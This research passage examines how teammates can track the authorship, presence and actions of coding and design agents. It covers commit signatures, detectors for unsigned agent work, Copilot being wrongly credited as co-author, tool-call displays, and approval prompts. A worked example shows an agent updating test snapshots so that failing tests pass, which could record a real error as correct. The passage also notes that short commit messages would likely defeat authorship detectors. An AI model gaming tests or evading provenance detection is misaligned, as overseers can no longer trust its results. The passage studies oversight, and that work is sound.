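| Author-name suffix | A tag added to a developer's name | "(aider)" | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | A file with settings or instructions for an agent | CLAUDE.md | 92.0% |

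The figure for configuration files means only that the file was genuine. It does not show that anyone used the agent.

Searching for bot accounts gives the cleanest results, and Khosravani and Mockus report that most studies of adoption rely on this method. However, it misses nearly all the commits of an agent that commits under its users' names. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for Claude Code's account found 28,154 commits, only 3.3% of the 850,157 found when message signatures were included. In the later snapshot, the account search found 4.0%. Even the combined total is a minimum, because it excludes commits with no bot account, signature or suffix. The MIP\* = RE repository gives a rough idea of how many such commits one project can contain.

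Aider, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, shows why the other searches are needed. The whole index for the December 2024 snapshot contained only four Aider configuration files, but the name search found 355 developers and 25,215 commits. Name searches can also return false matches. Khosravani and Mockus checked eight results from a search for authors called "Claude" in the October 2025 data and found that none was the agent, apparently because the search had picked up people named Claude.

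The name "GitHub Copilot" covers two ways of working, and only one is easy to see in commit records. In the editor, Copilot suggests code, and the developer accepts it into a file and commits the file as usual. In the December 2024 snapshot, 92,276 projects had Copilot instruction files, but the tool left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Copilot's autonomous agent, by contrast, commits under its own account. In October 2025 it had 1,127,201 commits in 85,739 projects, more than any other agent in the census. A teammate therefore can't tell from the name alone whether a person reviewed the code line by line as it appeared.

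Marks can also disappear after an agent has made them. When a team squash-merges a pull request, the site combines its commits into a single new one, and the agent's name on the originals may not carry over. Khosravani and Mockus give this as the reason their commit search found so little work by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The search found 843 Codex commits, while AIDev, a separate collection of agent pull requests, contains 814,522 from Codex. Of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev had found Codex, the search recovered 37. Claude Code shows the reverse pattern, with 5,137 pull requests in AIDev and 850,157 commits in the search.

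Whether teammates know that an agent wrote a piece of code can depend on when they look. A colleague reviewing a Codex pull request may see the agent's name in the label or the branch, but someone reading the project's history a year later may find only the name of the person who merged the code.

Robbes and colleagues found similar gaps using their own methods. In data from October 2025, more than 40% of projects with some trace of a coding agent had none in their commits. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it, while others may have used one without crediting it.

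### Recognising unsigned work

If marks are missing, it might be possible to identify an agent from the work itself. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established open-source repositories. They used signatures to label commits from five agents, then removed the signatures and trained programs to tell the agents' commits from people's. They tested the programs on commits from repositories not used in training.

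The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859, meaning that it would score a random agent commit above a random human commit about 86% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Agents had made only 5.9% of the test commits, and at that share the detector's precision was 0.332, so about two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labeled as people's.

If agents made 5,900 of 100,000 commits, the detector would find about half of those, some 2,900, and miss the other 3,000. It would also wrongly flag about 6% of the 94,100 human commits, or about 5,900. Even with this modest error rate, there would be about twice as many false flags as correct ones, because there are 16 times as many human commits as agent commits. Some of these apparent errors may be unsigned agent commits, since the study could only label a commit as human when it found no recognised mark. Horikawa and colleagues do not know which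 way such mislabelling biases their results.

The detectors mostly pick up wordiness. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human one. Removing all information about the message cut one detector's AUC from 0.792 to 0.645. The same detector scored 0.786 for Claude Code overall, but only 0.543, barely better than guessing, when each agent commit was compared with a human commit of similar size from the same repository, language and month. Telling an agent to write short messages would probably defeat the detector, and people's own messages have been getting longer.

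Detectors can also miss agents that were not in their training data. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of training, the detector still tended to rate its commits as more agent-like than people's, with an AUC of 0.702. But with the cut-off chosen on the other agents, it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Performance also varied over time. A detector trained on data from June 2025 scored 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's commits contained its usual template text.

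*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) had better results with pull requests, which contain more text than single commits. It separated agents' pull requests from people's with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect. The title and description alone gave 0.85, and the code alone gave 0.65. In a stricter test on unseen repositories with both agent and human authors, the title and description gave 0.81.

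Part of AgenTag's advantage comes from an easier test, in which agents had written half of the pull requests. When both studies used only commit messages and a balanced sample, their scores were nearly the same (0.78 for Horikawa and colleagues and 0.77 for Ghaleb). A detector might do better on a team where agents write half the code, because that team is closer to the balanced test than the average open-source project was. But the team would also need a detector less, because its members already know that any change may come from an agent.

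Ghaleb also tried to tell the agents apart after removing every mention of their names and tools. Codex and Copilot remained easy to recognise, with F1 scores above 0.97. Copilot opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit titled "Initial plan", for example, and Codex writes unusually short descriptions. These habits work much like consequential communication, since a colleague who has seen a few "Initial plan" commits will recognise Copilot by them even though nobody put them there for that purpose. Claude Code was much harder to identify, with an F1 score of 0.446. Its score rose to 0.717 when Ghaleb put the names, links and trailers back, so recognising it depended largely on marks that a user can switch off.

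The same work found an explicit mark of an AI tool, such as a "Generated with" line, in 334 (5.0%) of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev listed as human. AIDev had labelled pull requests by the account that submitted them. Researchers who use these labels to compare human code with AI code are therefore counting some AI code as human.

Guessing whether an agent wrote code can harm individual people. Horikawa and colleagues describe a contributor who sent an open-source media player a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. It had no agent signature, but the maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The available evidence doesn't show who was right, and neither would a detector that is wrong about two of every three commits it flags. Horikawa and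 colleagues suggest using detectors to choose which commits to review first. A maintainer who needs to know where code came from should ask contributors to disclose it, for instance with an automatic check for a trailer.

### Credit for work that Copilot had not done

Disclosing AI authorship helps only if the disclosure is accurate. In April 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, began adding Copilot as a co-author to commits written without its help.

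In March, VS Code gained a setting that could add a "Co-authored-by: Copilot" trailer to commits when AI had contributed code. It was off by default. On 16 April, a member of the VS Code team approved a change that switched the default to "all", the broadest option, which covered any AI involvement, even completing a single line. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git* reports that no release note or notification told users about the change. Developers then found the trailer on commits made with the editor's AI features disabled. One developer discarded a commit message that Copilot had suggested and wrote a new one by hand, but Copilot still appeared as co-author.

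The editor added the line after the developer had finished the commit message, so it did not appear in the box where people check what they are about to commit. The developer, who knew best who had written the code, therefore had no chance to correct the record before it was saved, and teammates could see the claim before the developer knew about it.

For some developers, this was a serious problem. One wrote that they could now appear to be using an AI tool their company had not approved, and Windows Central took the headline *This could cost people their jobs* from that comment. The team member who had approved the change apologised for turning it on without enough checking, and said it was meant to support something that some customers expected. Microsoft switched the default back to off and corrected the faulty detection. According to Windows Central, the team member said the reversal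 was because of the bug, not the complaints, which several commenters refused to believe.

The evidence suggests that missing marks are far more common than false ones. Missing marks leave teammates with too little information, while false ones give them wrong information about a named colleague and make the accurate marks less believable. False marks also make it less clear how much the agent did. When Khosravani and Mockus hand-checked message signatures, 139 of the 146 genuine ones were on commits that the agent had written or formatted in full. If editors add the same kind of line after completing one variable name, teammates can no longer take it as a sign that an agent did most of the work.

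### Recording the agent and the initiator

GitHub's Copilot coding agent avoids the problem of inherited names by working under its own account. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that each of the agent's commits lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author. A trailer in the commit message links to the session log. Teammates can therefore see which product made the commit and whom to ask about it.

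This reverses the usual order for local agents, where the developer is the author and the agent is the co-author. On a commit from Copilot's cloud agent, the "co-author" can be somebody who typed a two-line request and never touched the code, while on a commit from a local terminal it can be the software that wrote every line. People who know the convention can allow for this, but anyone who counts co-authors to measure contributions will get odd results, and a new colleague could easily take Ines for the second programmer on a change she had only requested. A separate trailer for the initiator would be clearer.

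The author field of a commit is just text, so anybody can type "Copilot" into it. Signing a commit guards against this. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code that matches only that commit, and GitHub checks the code. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* announces that the agent now signs all of its commits, which appear with the label "Verified". The label confirms that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. Signing also lets the agent work in repositories that require signed commits, which it couldn't do before.

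A valid signature on a commit can mislead teammates about who wrote it. Suppose Ines's laptop signs her commits automatically. A local agent that commits with her settings may then get her signature as well as her name, and teammates would see "Verified" beside a commit she has never read, because her key did sign it. Signing prevents impersonation, but a team has to give the agent its own identity before signatures can show whether Ines or the agent made a commit.

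All of these methods describe a whole commit, which often mixes lines from several sources. Ines might accept forty lines from the agent, rewrite six of them and add ten of her own. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for recording the origin of each range of lines. Each record refers to one version of the code and can label the ranges in each file as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also hold the model version, the tool's name and version, and a link to the conversation that produced the code.

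To find out who wrote a line, a person or program uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, then finds the trace for that commit and file and looks for the range that includes the line. A range can also have a content hash, a short code calculated from its text, which helps to track a passage that has moved. If an agent writes a script that generates code, the specification still attributes that code to the agent.

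Agent Trace has gaps where the census found real losses. It lets each tool decide where to store the records and what to do when developers merge or rearrange commits. A squash merge creates a new commit, so a trace tied to the old one will not be found unless a tool carries it over. Most fields are optional, and a valid record can contain little more than a file, a range of lines and the word "ai". The specification has no dedicated field for the initiator or the account, though a company could add them as extra data. It is designed to distinguish AI code from human code, so a teammate looking for a person to talk to about the code would also need the commit.

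The table compares what a teammate can learn from each kind of record. It omits signatures because they confirm an identity without adding another.

| Record | Product | Model version | Running instance | Initiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name only | No | No | No | Yes, but looks like the writer |
| Developer as author, agent as co-author | Yes | In some trailers | No | Usually, as author |
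| Copilot as author, initiator as co-author | Yes | No | Through the link to the log | Yes, as co-author |
| Agent Trace | If filled in | If filled in | If the conversation is linked | No field |

No single row covers everything, but a team could get close by combining the third and fourth. The details would also have to survive merging. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agent developers record authorship when code is committed, in a form that later edits and squash merges cannot remove. Khosravani and Mockus call for a standard trailer for all tools, modelled on the "Signed-off-by" line that open-source contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit their code.

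### Presence and ownership

Presence concerns who is in the workspace now, unlike authorship, which concerns work already done. Commits are a poor guide to presence because an agent commits only once it has something to deliver.

A configuration file shows at most that somebody has set up a project for an agent. In the April 2026 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 21,078 projects with configuration files for Claude, and 63.6% of them also had at least one commit with a recognised Claude mark. The rest may use Claude without leaving a mark, or may have tried it once and stopped. The absence of a file is also inconclusive. Robbes and colleagues estimate that a fifth of projects with such files keep all of them on individual developers' machines, outside the shared repository.

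The initiator's presence also no longer shows whether work is under way. In the MIP\* = RE project, automatic repair continued on a pull request after the session that opened it had ended. A teammate who saw that the developer had gone home might reasonably have concluded that nobody was working on that branch and started to edit it. To stop agents from colliding with one another, the project's software ran different kinds of repair in a fixed order and cancelled a repair job when a newer commit arrived. A human colleague about to edit the branch would have needed some visible sign that a job was running.

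Without an indicator that an agent is running, people rely on assumptions. The students in Graf and colleagues' project mostly assumed that their partners used AI as they did, and they were poor judges of their partners' habits even over several weeks. They probably could not have told whether a partner's agent was running on a given afternoon.

Making agents visible to the whole group raises the question of whose they are. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025) studied this in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, in which 14 teams (30 participants) spent a week on writing projects in an editor with built-in agents. Each agent had a profile that everyone on the team could see. Participants treated the profiles as personal territory but the agents' output as shared material. The study was small and short, so this may partly reflect ordinary politeness in a new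 tool.

If the pattern holds, an agent's identity display needs to show who wrote its profile as well as who gave it the current task, since these may be different people. A teammate who dislikes one paragraph can rewrite it, but if the agent keeps producing similar paragraphs, the teammate needs to know whom to ask to change the profile.

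## What: current actions and the objects they affect

A teammate may know that Ines's agent is running without knowing what it is doing. When a person works at a table, a teammate can usually tell by looking at their hands, because cutting looks different from gluing and the hands are next to the object being worked on. A glance therefore shows two awareness elements, the action and the artifact.

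Groupware designers tried to preserve this. Gutwin and Greenberg point out that a telepointer's characteristic motions show what someone is doing, and that its closeness to an object strongly suggests they are using that object. They suggest adding animations to very brief actions so that others have time to notice them. Closeness is a useful clue only with direct manipulation, in which people point at objects and drag them.

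An observer has to infer what an agent is doing from its tool calls, because an agent that works through them doesn't point at anything. Each call includes the tool's name and its arguments, which are the details the tool needs, such as a file or a search term. The call also has a result once the harness has carried it out. The observer has to use these to work out the action and the artifact separately, and the artifact is often harder to identify.

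### A stream of tool calls

Suppose Ines asks the agent to put the day before the month wherever the app displays a date. The harness might record these six calls:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | "formatDate" in the folder `src` | 41 matching lines in 17 files |
| 2 | read | `src/dates.ts` | The file's 212 lines |
| 3 | edit | `src/dates.ts`: replace "MM/DD/YYYY" with "DD/MM/YYYY" | 1 replacement |
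| 4 | shell | `npx jest dates` | 12 tests passed, 2 failed |
| 5 | shell | `npx jest dates -u` | 14 tests passed, 2 snapshots updated |
| 6 | shell | `npx prettier --write src` | A list of 312 files |

The shell tool runs any command a developer could type into a terminal. The program Jest runs tests, and Prettier rewrites code in a uniform layout.

The stream is a complete record of what the agent requested and what came back, but it is harder to read than the table suggests. The real stream would include all 41 matching lines, the whole file and all 312 file names, a total of 565 lines for three of the six steps. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugger for people who build coding agents, describes the same problem with raw logs, which contain everything about a run but are hard to follow because of their low-level detail. Viewers with search and filters help, but they still present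 one long sequence of events.

Apart from the difficulty of length, an observer has to know Jest to understand step 5 from the stream. Step 5 differs from step 4 only by the characters `-u`. Some of the tests compare the app's output with a saved copy of the expected output, called a snapshot. Two of these tests failed in step 4 because the dates no longer matched. The `-u` made Jest overwrite the saved copies with the new output, so the tests then passed.

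Gutwin and Greenberg distinguish literal displays, which show information in its original form, from symbolic ones, which extract part of it. They prefer literal displays inside the workspace because people can use the skills they already have for watching others. A tool-call stream is also literal, but few people have much practice reading one, and it usually appears in a different window from the objects the agent is changing. The case for literal displays is therefore weaker for agents than for telepointers.

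### What labels leave out

Replacing each call with a short label would make the stream easy to follow, but it can hide what a call changed. Ines's stream would become "searching", "reading", "editing", "running tests", "running tests" and "formatting". Steps 4 and 5 have the same label, although step 4 checked the app against its expected output and step 5 changed the expected output. That may be fine here, since Ines wanted the dates to change. But if one of the two failures had come from a real mistake, the agent would have recorded the mistake as correct, and someone who saw only the labels would have no reason to check.

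Researchers have built several displays of this kind, which assign the labels in different ways. In *TraceView* (2026), a tool for studying agents that repair programs, people label the steps by hand, using eight categories such as "Locate", "Run tests" and "Refactor". The tool stores the raw content separately from the labels. Labelling by hand suits research but is too slow for following an agent live.

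Software can do it faster by relying on the type of tool. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws an agent's run as a diagram while it happens. It sorts the agent's actions into 12 types in seven categories. Reading and searching, for example, belong to one category, and writing to another. However, all shell commands are a single type, so steps 4, 5 and 6 would look alike, and so would a command that deleted the whole folder. VibeTrace shows failed actions in red, and users can hover over any action to see its arguments and output, but they must first have a reason to check that action.

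The same command can also have different purposes at different times. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) includes a run in which an agent fixed a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The agent ran one command early, while looking for the source of the bug, and again later as a check. The viewer shows that command in a different colour for each phase. A program that labelled commands by their wording alone would give both uses the same label.

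A language model can use the context to summarize each step, which is how *AgentStepper* makes long messages readable. But somebody may need to check the summary too. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 people, eight of them software engineers, who had used coding agents for more than a year. The interviewees doubted summaries that agents wrote about their own work, because these described actions without evidence that the agent had carried them out. They preferred displays built from observable actions. Twelve interviews can't establish how often such summaries are wrong, but the preference makes sense, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may well repeat the misunderstanding in its summary.

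Labels make the order of events visible. *Agent ATO* (2026) turns a coding agent's log into a timeline of small rectangles, one for each step. A developer can see whether the agent looked at the relevant files before editing them, checked its changes, or went back to exploring after a failure. Finding any of these in 565 lines of text would take some time.

In a controlled study by Yan and colleagues, 20 people with experience of coding agents followed what an agent had done and found its errors more accurately and efficiently with VibeTrace's display than with the ordinary logs of the agent it builds on. However, understanding the run was their whole task, whereas a teammate with other work might look at the display for only two seconds.

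Designers can also combine the two forms. In March 2026, GitHub changed the session logs of its Copilot coding agent to hide the details of a sub-agent's work by default. A status line shows what the sub-agent is currently doing, and a reader can expand it to see the full output. This works well if the status line includes whatever would make a reader want to expand it. For step 5, "running tests, 2 expected results changed" would be much more useful than "running tests". To produce that line, the software has to detect what the command changed.

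### Working out which objects an action affects

For some calls, the artifact is easy to identify. The arguments of steps 2 and 3 include the path of the file that the agent read and edited. Shell commands are different, as the last three steps show. Suppose that Prettier found 26 files with an untidy layout:

| Step | What the command names | Project files it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tests with "dates" in their file name | None |
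| 5 | The same tests | One file of saved test output |
| 6 | The folder `src` | 26 of 312 files |

The command in step 6 would have changed nothing if the code had already been tidy, and could have rewritten all 312 files if nobody had ever formatted the project. The command would be worded the same either way, so a display of the artifact has to compute what the command affected.

The most general method is to compare the files before and after the command. Git can already list the differences, however complicated the command is. But this method doesn't detect changes outside the files that Git tracks, such as a row in a database or a ticket on another server, or anything the command only read. It also doesn't show who made a change. If Ines fixes a typo while Prettier is running, her fix appears in the same list as the agent's changes.

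Software can also analyse the command itself. *Graphectory Viewer* splits chained shell commands into their parts and turns each part into a structured record, which helps it show when the agent accessed each file. This method can detect file reads if the command names the file. A command that runs a script usually names only the script, so someone would have to read the script to learn which files it changes.

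Neither method is enough for a person who has to decide beforehand whether to allow an action. The Git command `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes but contains no file names, so the damage it can do depends on what is uncommitted when it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one solution. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. Before a command like this one, the harness gives the classifier the repository's current status, which shows what the command would discard. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier also checks whether the destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination could be a leak to a public one.

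Here the information goes to a program, but a person would need it just as much. The prompt "discard uncommitted changes in 9 files, 4 of them edited by Ines today" would be far easier to judge than the bare command.

### Designers and an agent on one canvas

On a design canvas, each operation usually specifies the shape it acts on, so the artifact is much easier to identify. A display can also show the agent working on that shape. Kihoon Son and colleagues tested this in the two studies in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, both of which used Figma, a program for designing web pages and app screens on a shared canvas.

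In the first study, 10 professional designers each spent about an hour and a half working with the agent and being interviewed. They gave it spoken instructions, and could click on an object while saying something like "make this larger". The agent could perform 38 operations, such as creating a rectangle or adding a shadow, and each one appeared on the canvas as the agent carried it out. A small floating character showed where on the canvas the agent was working. The designers first used the agent to make one section of a web page, then a whole page.

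This restored much of the information people get from watching a colleague's hands. One designer said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." All 10 designers could anticipate the agent's next steps. Five noticed while it was still working that it had misunderstood the task, and four realised that their own instructions had been unclear. Designers also did related work while the agent was busy. One saw the direction it was taking with the top of the page and started looking for reference images for the next section.

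Seeing the work in progress also made most of the designers want to join in, but the agent sometimes reverted their edits or misread what they were for. After each round of operations, the agent's software compared the whole canvas before and after and checked whether the plan was complete. It did not separate the designer's changes from the agent's, so if a designer had meanwhile made a heading smaller, the software could treat that as a fault to fix. Designers whose edits were reverted or misread stopped intervening and saved their ideas for the interview. Six said that other agents had already made them wary of interrupting.

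The study had no version of the agent with hidden steps, so the designers were comparing the agent with other tools from memory. The study therefore can't show how much the visible steps improved the work. But the reverted edits are clearly a software fault, and ten people are enough to reveal a fault of that kind.

### How the second agent separated people's edits from its own

For the second study, Son and colleagues built an agent called Cleo that keeps track of what the designer does. It works in three stages:

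1. When the designer gives Cleo a task, the software compares the canvas with its state at the end of Cleo's last run. Cleo was idle in between, so every difference must be the designer's work.
2. While Cleo is working, the software compares three things after each round: the canvas before the round, the canvas now, and the results that Cleo's own tool calls returned. A change that matches the tool results is Cleo's. If an object now differs from what the tool results would lead one to expect, the software attributes the difference to the designer.
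3. The software then decides whether to change the plan. By default it keeps the plan and works around the designer's edits. It changes the plan only if the edits conflict with the general direction, or if the designer has given a new instruction.

Suppose Cleo's tool call returns a blue button 120 pixels wide, but the canvas now contains a green one of the same width. The designer changed Cleo's button to green, so Cleo should leave it green. If the designer has also added the second button in the plan, Cleo should move on to the third.

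The comparison is inexact because a language model makes it from a description and a picture of the canvas, and the description gives full details only for top-level objects. The model can therefore more easily miss a change deep inside a group. The study recorded how designers behaved but did not measure how often Cleo attributed changes correctly. The method also finds the designer's edits by elimination, so with two designers on the canvas, it could establish that Cleo had not changed the button, but not which designer had.

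The first study shows why awareness has to work in both directions. People at a table avoid each other's hands because they can all see them. Gutwin and Greenberg cite earlier findings that groupware often needs no locks, which stop two people from editing the same object at once, as long as everyone can see what the others are using. In the first study, only the designers could see this. They could avoid the agent's work, but the agent could not avoid theirs, and a better display for the designers would not have changed that. The safest course was therefore to leave the canvas alone.

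The same applies to agents that work on code. In the MIP\* = RE project, a newer commit cancels a repair job, which gives the agent a very simple form of awareness. This rule covers only committed changes, so it doesn't protect a colleague who is halfway through an edit.

### What designers did while the second agent worked

Twelve professional designers used Cleo to make a missing section of an existing web page and to design a new page from scratch. A day or so later, they watched clips of themselves and explained what they had been doing and why. Son and colleagues divided the recordings into 255 turns, each covering everything Cleo did in response to one request, and noted what the designer did in each turn.

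| What the designer did | Turns | Share of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 179 | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 177 | 69.4% |
| Worked on the canvas alongside it | 86 | 33.7% |
| Gave it further instructions or a new task | 68 | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 18 | 7.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. They left Cleo alone throughout 76 turns (29.8%) and only watched in 36 (14.1%). In another 101 turns, they left Cleo alone at some moments and watched at others, often along with something else. Designers typically checked on Cleo between periods of their own work.

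In 115 of the 179 turns in which designers watched, they also worked alongside Cleo, instructed it or stopped it. They never did any of these in a turn without watching first.

Some designers edited the same object as Cleo, or changed one element to show what they wanted done to the rest. Others completed a part of the job that Cleo had not reached yet, or copied its unfinished work to use or develop separately. They intervened because of poor quality in 15.3% of turns and a misunderstanding in 10.6%, but also because they wanted to see or use a result sooner (14.5%) or felt ready to work on fine details (9.8%). A more reliable agent would therefore remove only some of the reasons to watch it.

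What people want to see also varies with their situation. Designers who didn't yet know what Cleo could do often watched it from start to finish without stepping in, even when they had a reason to. Some wanted to follow individual operations when the stakes were high, and others preferred larger milestones when they wanted to work quickly.

Only twelve people produced the 255 turns, so a few who watched closely could shift the percentages considerably. The sessions were short, and Son and colleagues chose the tasks and did not vary the agent's speed. Above all, design on a canvas is unusually easy to watch. A new button is visible at once and needs no explanation, whereas Ines would have to know what `-u` means. The 70.2% shows that people will watch an agent when the display makes it easy and the result matters to them. There is little reason to expect the same figure for developers watching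 a terminal full of text.

### Approving actions without a close look

A coding harness can stop before an action and ask the initiator for approval. The prompt shows them that one action while they can still prevent it. How well this works depends on whether people read the prompt.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, asking how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The rate was 61% among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

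The 61% needs careful reading because it includes every developer who often approved at least one of the seven types. The share of all developers who did this for any single type was much lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is also sensible.

But reviewing the code can't make up for carelessly approving an agent's action, because the finished code may not show that the agent read a password file or deleted a table of customer records. The developers who cared most about quality checked the code the agent produced, and many paid less attention to actions that affected other things.

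Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. The gap probably doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show what caused it.

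However, developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines that a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They recommend that agents display the computed artifact by showing in advance which files or other resources an action will touch and how it will change them. It is not yet known whether this would lead to better decisions or only to more confident ones.

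All of these answers are self-reported, and people may not remember how closely they read a prompt last month. The survey also didn't ask about allowlists, which let developers approve certain commands in advance. Wu and colleagues discarded most of the 583 submissions, many because respondents had rushed, and they can't be sure they caught every fake or careless one.

Approval prompts also don't help teammates, who never see them. A record of the agent's actions could help, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

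### Automatic approval and interruptions

Usage data don't depend on people's memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code up to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

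Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every action. Wu and colleagues' survey fits that interpretation, since 57% of developers said they watched their agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands.

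Interrupting an agent is weak evidence that a person is aware of its actions. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that they were following the work. The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and someone can notice a stuck agent without knowing what it is doing. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which people interrupt more often. Claude sorted the interruptions by reason, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations. About 91% of experienced users' turns contained no interruption, and it is unclear from the data whether people watched those turns and were satisfied or were not watching.

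Figures published by Anthropic in August 2026 cast more doubt on the approval prompts themselves. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users weren't reading the prompts.

In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share of commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

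The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so developers on real projects may well be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading prompts that are almost always harmless.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans that month. The case for this as a safety measure is strong, but it reduces awareness, because a permission prompt also shows the initiator what the agent is about to do. In auto mode, an initiator who isn't watching the stream may learn about an action only if the classifier blocks it and the agent then asks for help. The harness could compensate by showing what the agent's actions have changed, which people can see at a glance, instead of asking for permission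 dozens of times a day.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. Some who rejected a plan may only have wanted a small revision. But a plan connects the separate actions to a purpose, and Ines can judge whether that purpose is right without knowing what `-u` does.

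## Intention: what the agent is trying to do and will do next

Gutwin and Greenberg use "intention" for two different things. In their list of elements, it means the goal an action is part of, and in their list of display techniques, it means what the person is going to do. People working around a table can often see both at a glance, but people working with an agent may know only one. Ines may know exactly why the agent is working but not which file it will change next, while a teammate may see that a job will start at two in the morning without knowing what it is for.

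### Predicting from movement and from habit

Gutwin and Greenberg illustrate prediction with a hand moving towards a pair of scissors. Anyone watching can guess that the person is about to pick them up, in time to pass them over, keep out of the way or take them first. The guess is better if the watcher also knows what the person is working on. Groupware can allow the same kind of guess by showing a remote cursor moving in real time, so Gutwin and Greenberg count frame rate as a way to display intention. The only other technique they list is letting people mark the objects they mean to use.

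People can see a hand reaching for an object, but nothing in the workspace moves toward a file before the harness executes a tool call. Designers working with the Figma agent could anticipate its next steps, but they were watching it build objects on a canvas one small operation at a time. In a terminal, the closest equivalent to seeing the hand move is an approval prompt, which only the person who started the agent sees.

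People also predict over longer periods by learning what usually comes next. This works better with agents, because they have habits. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied a bug-fixing agent whose standard instructions set out four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Without this plan in its instructions, the agent still mostly followed all four phases with the model Devstral-small, but with two DeepSeek models it mostly just found the code and patched it. Someone who has learned to expect a test before every patch may therefore be wrong when the team switches models.

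### Substitutes for seeing the hand move

For anything more specific than habit, people depend on text and marks.

| Source | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | What the initiator asked for | How the agent will interpret it | Initiator, and teammates if the task is public |
| Plan or to-do list | Steps the model proposed at one moment | Whether the agent will follow them | Initiator |
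| Progress message | What the model reported doing or being about to do | Whether it did it | Initiator, or readers of the channel where it appears |
| Written reasoning | Considerations the model wrote out before acting | Whether they drove the action | Initiator at most, sometimes only as a summary |
| Claim on a ticket or file | That the agent has reserved the object, or someone has assigned it | Whether work is under way, and what else will change | Anyone who opens the object |

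The task text is the best evidence of what Ines wants. The task is to put the day before the month wherever the app displays a date. A teammate who reads this knows the goal, but not whether the agent will count dates in exported spreadsheets as "displayed".

A plan is closer to the agent's behaviour. If its third step is "update the date tests", a teammate who relies on those tests can object before the agent overwrites the expected output. Some developers ask agents for plans. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath et al., 2025) analysed 91 files of standing instructions that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. Some files required the agent to compare approaches and present a plan for approval before complex work. One required it to explain, after every prompt, how it had revised its plan and why. The files don't show whether the agent complied.

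Progress messages cover a shorter period. "I'll update the tests next" predicts perhaps the next few tool calls, much as "I'm going to cut this article" predicted the speaker's next actions in the newspaper task.

A claim derives directly from Gutwin and Greenberg's marked objects. It works for teammates as well as the initiator, because the mark is on the object they were about to pick up. But a claim can outlast the work, since the agent's name may stay on the ticket for days if its session crashes. A claim also covers only the object it marks, so a claim on the date ticket would not have warned anyone that Prettier was about to rewrite 26 files. People can also see a claim where there is none, as Team Agent's colleagues did when it reacted to their requests with an emoji.

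### Whether the future can now be an element

Gutwin and Greenberg left the future out of their framework because people have to infer it. Agents seem to remove this objection. Unlike a colleague at a table, an agent can have a written list of its next actions before it does any of them, and a teammate could read that list as easily as a file's history.

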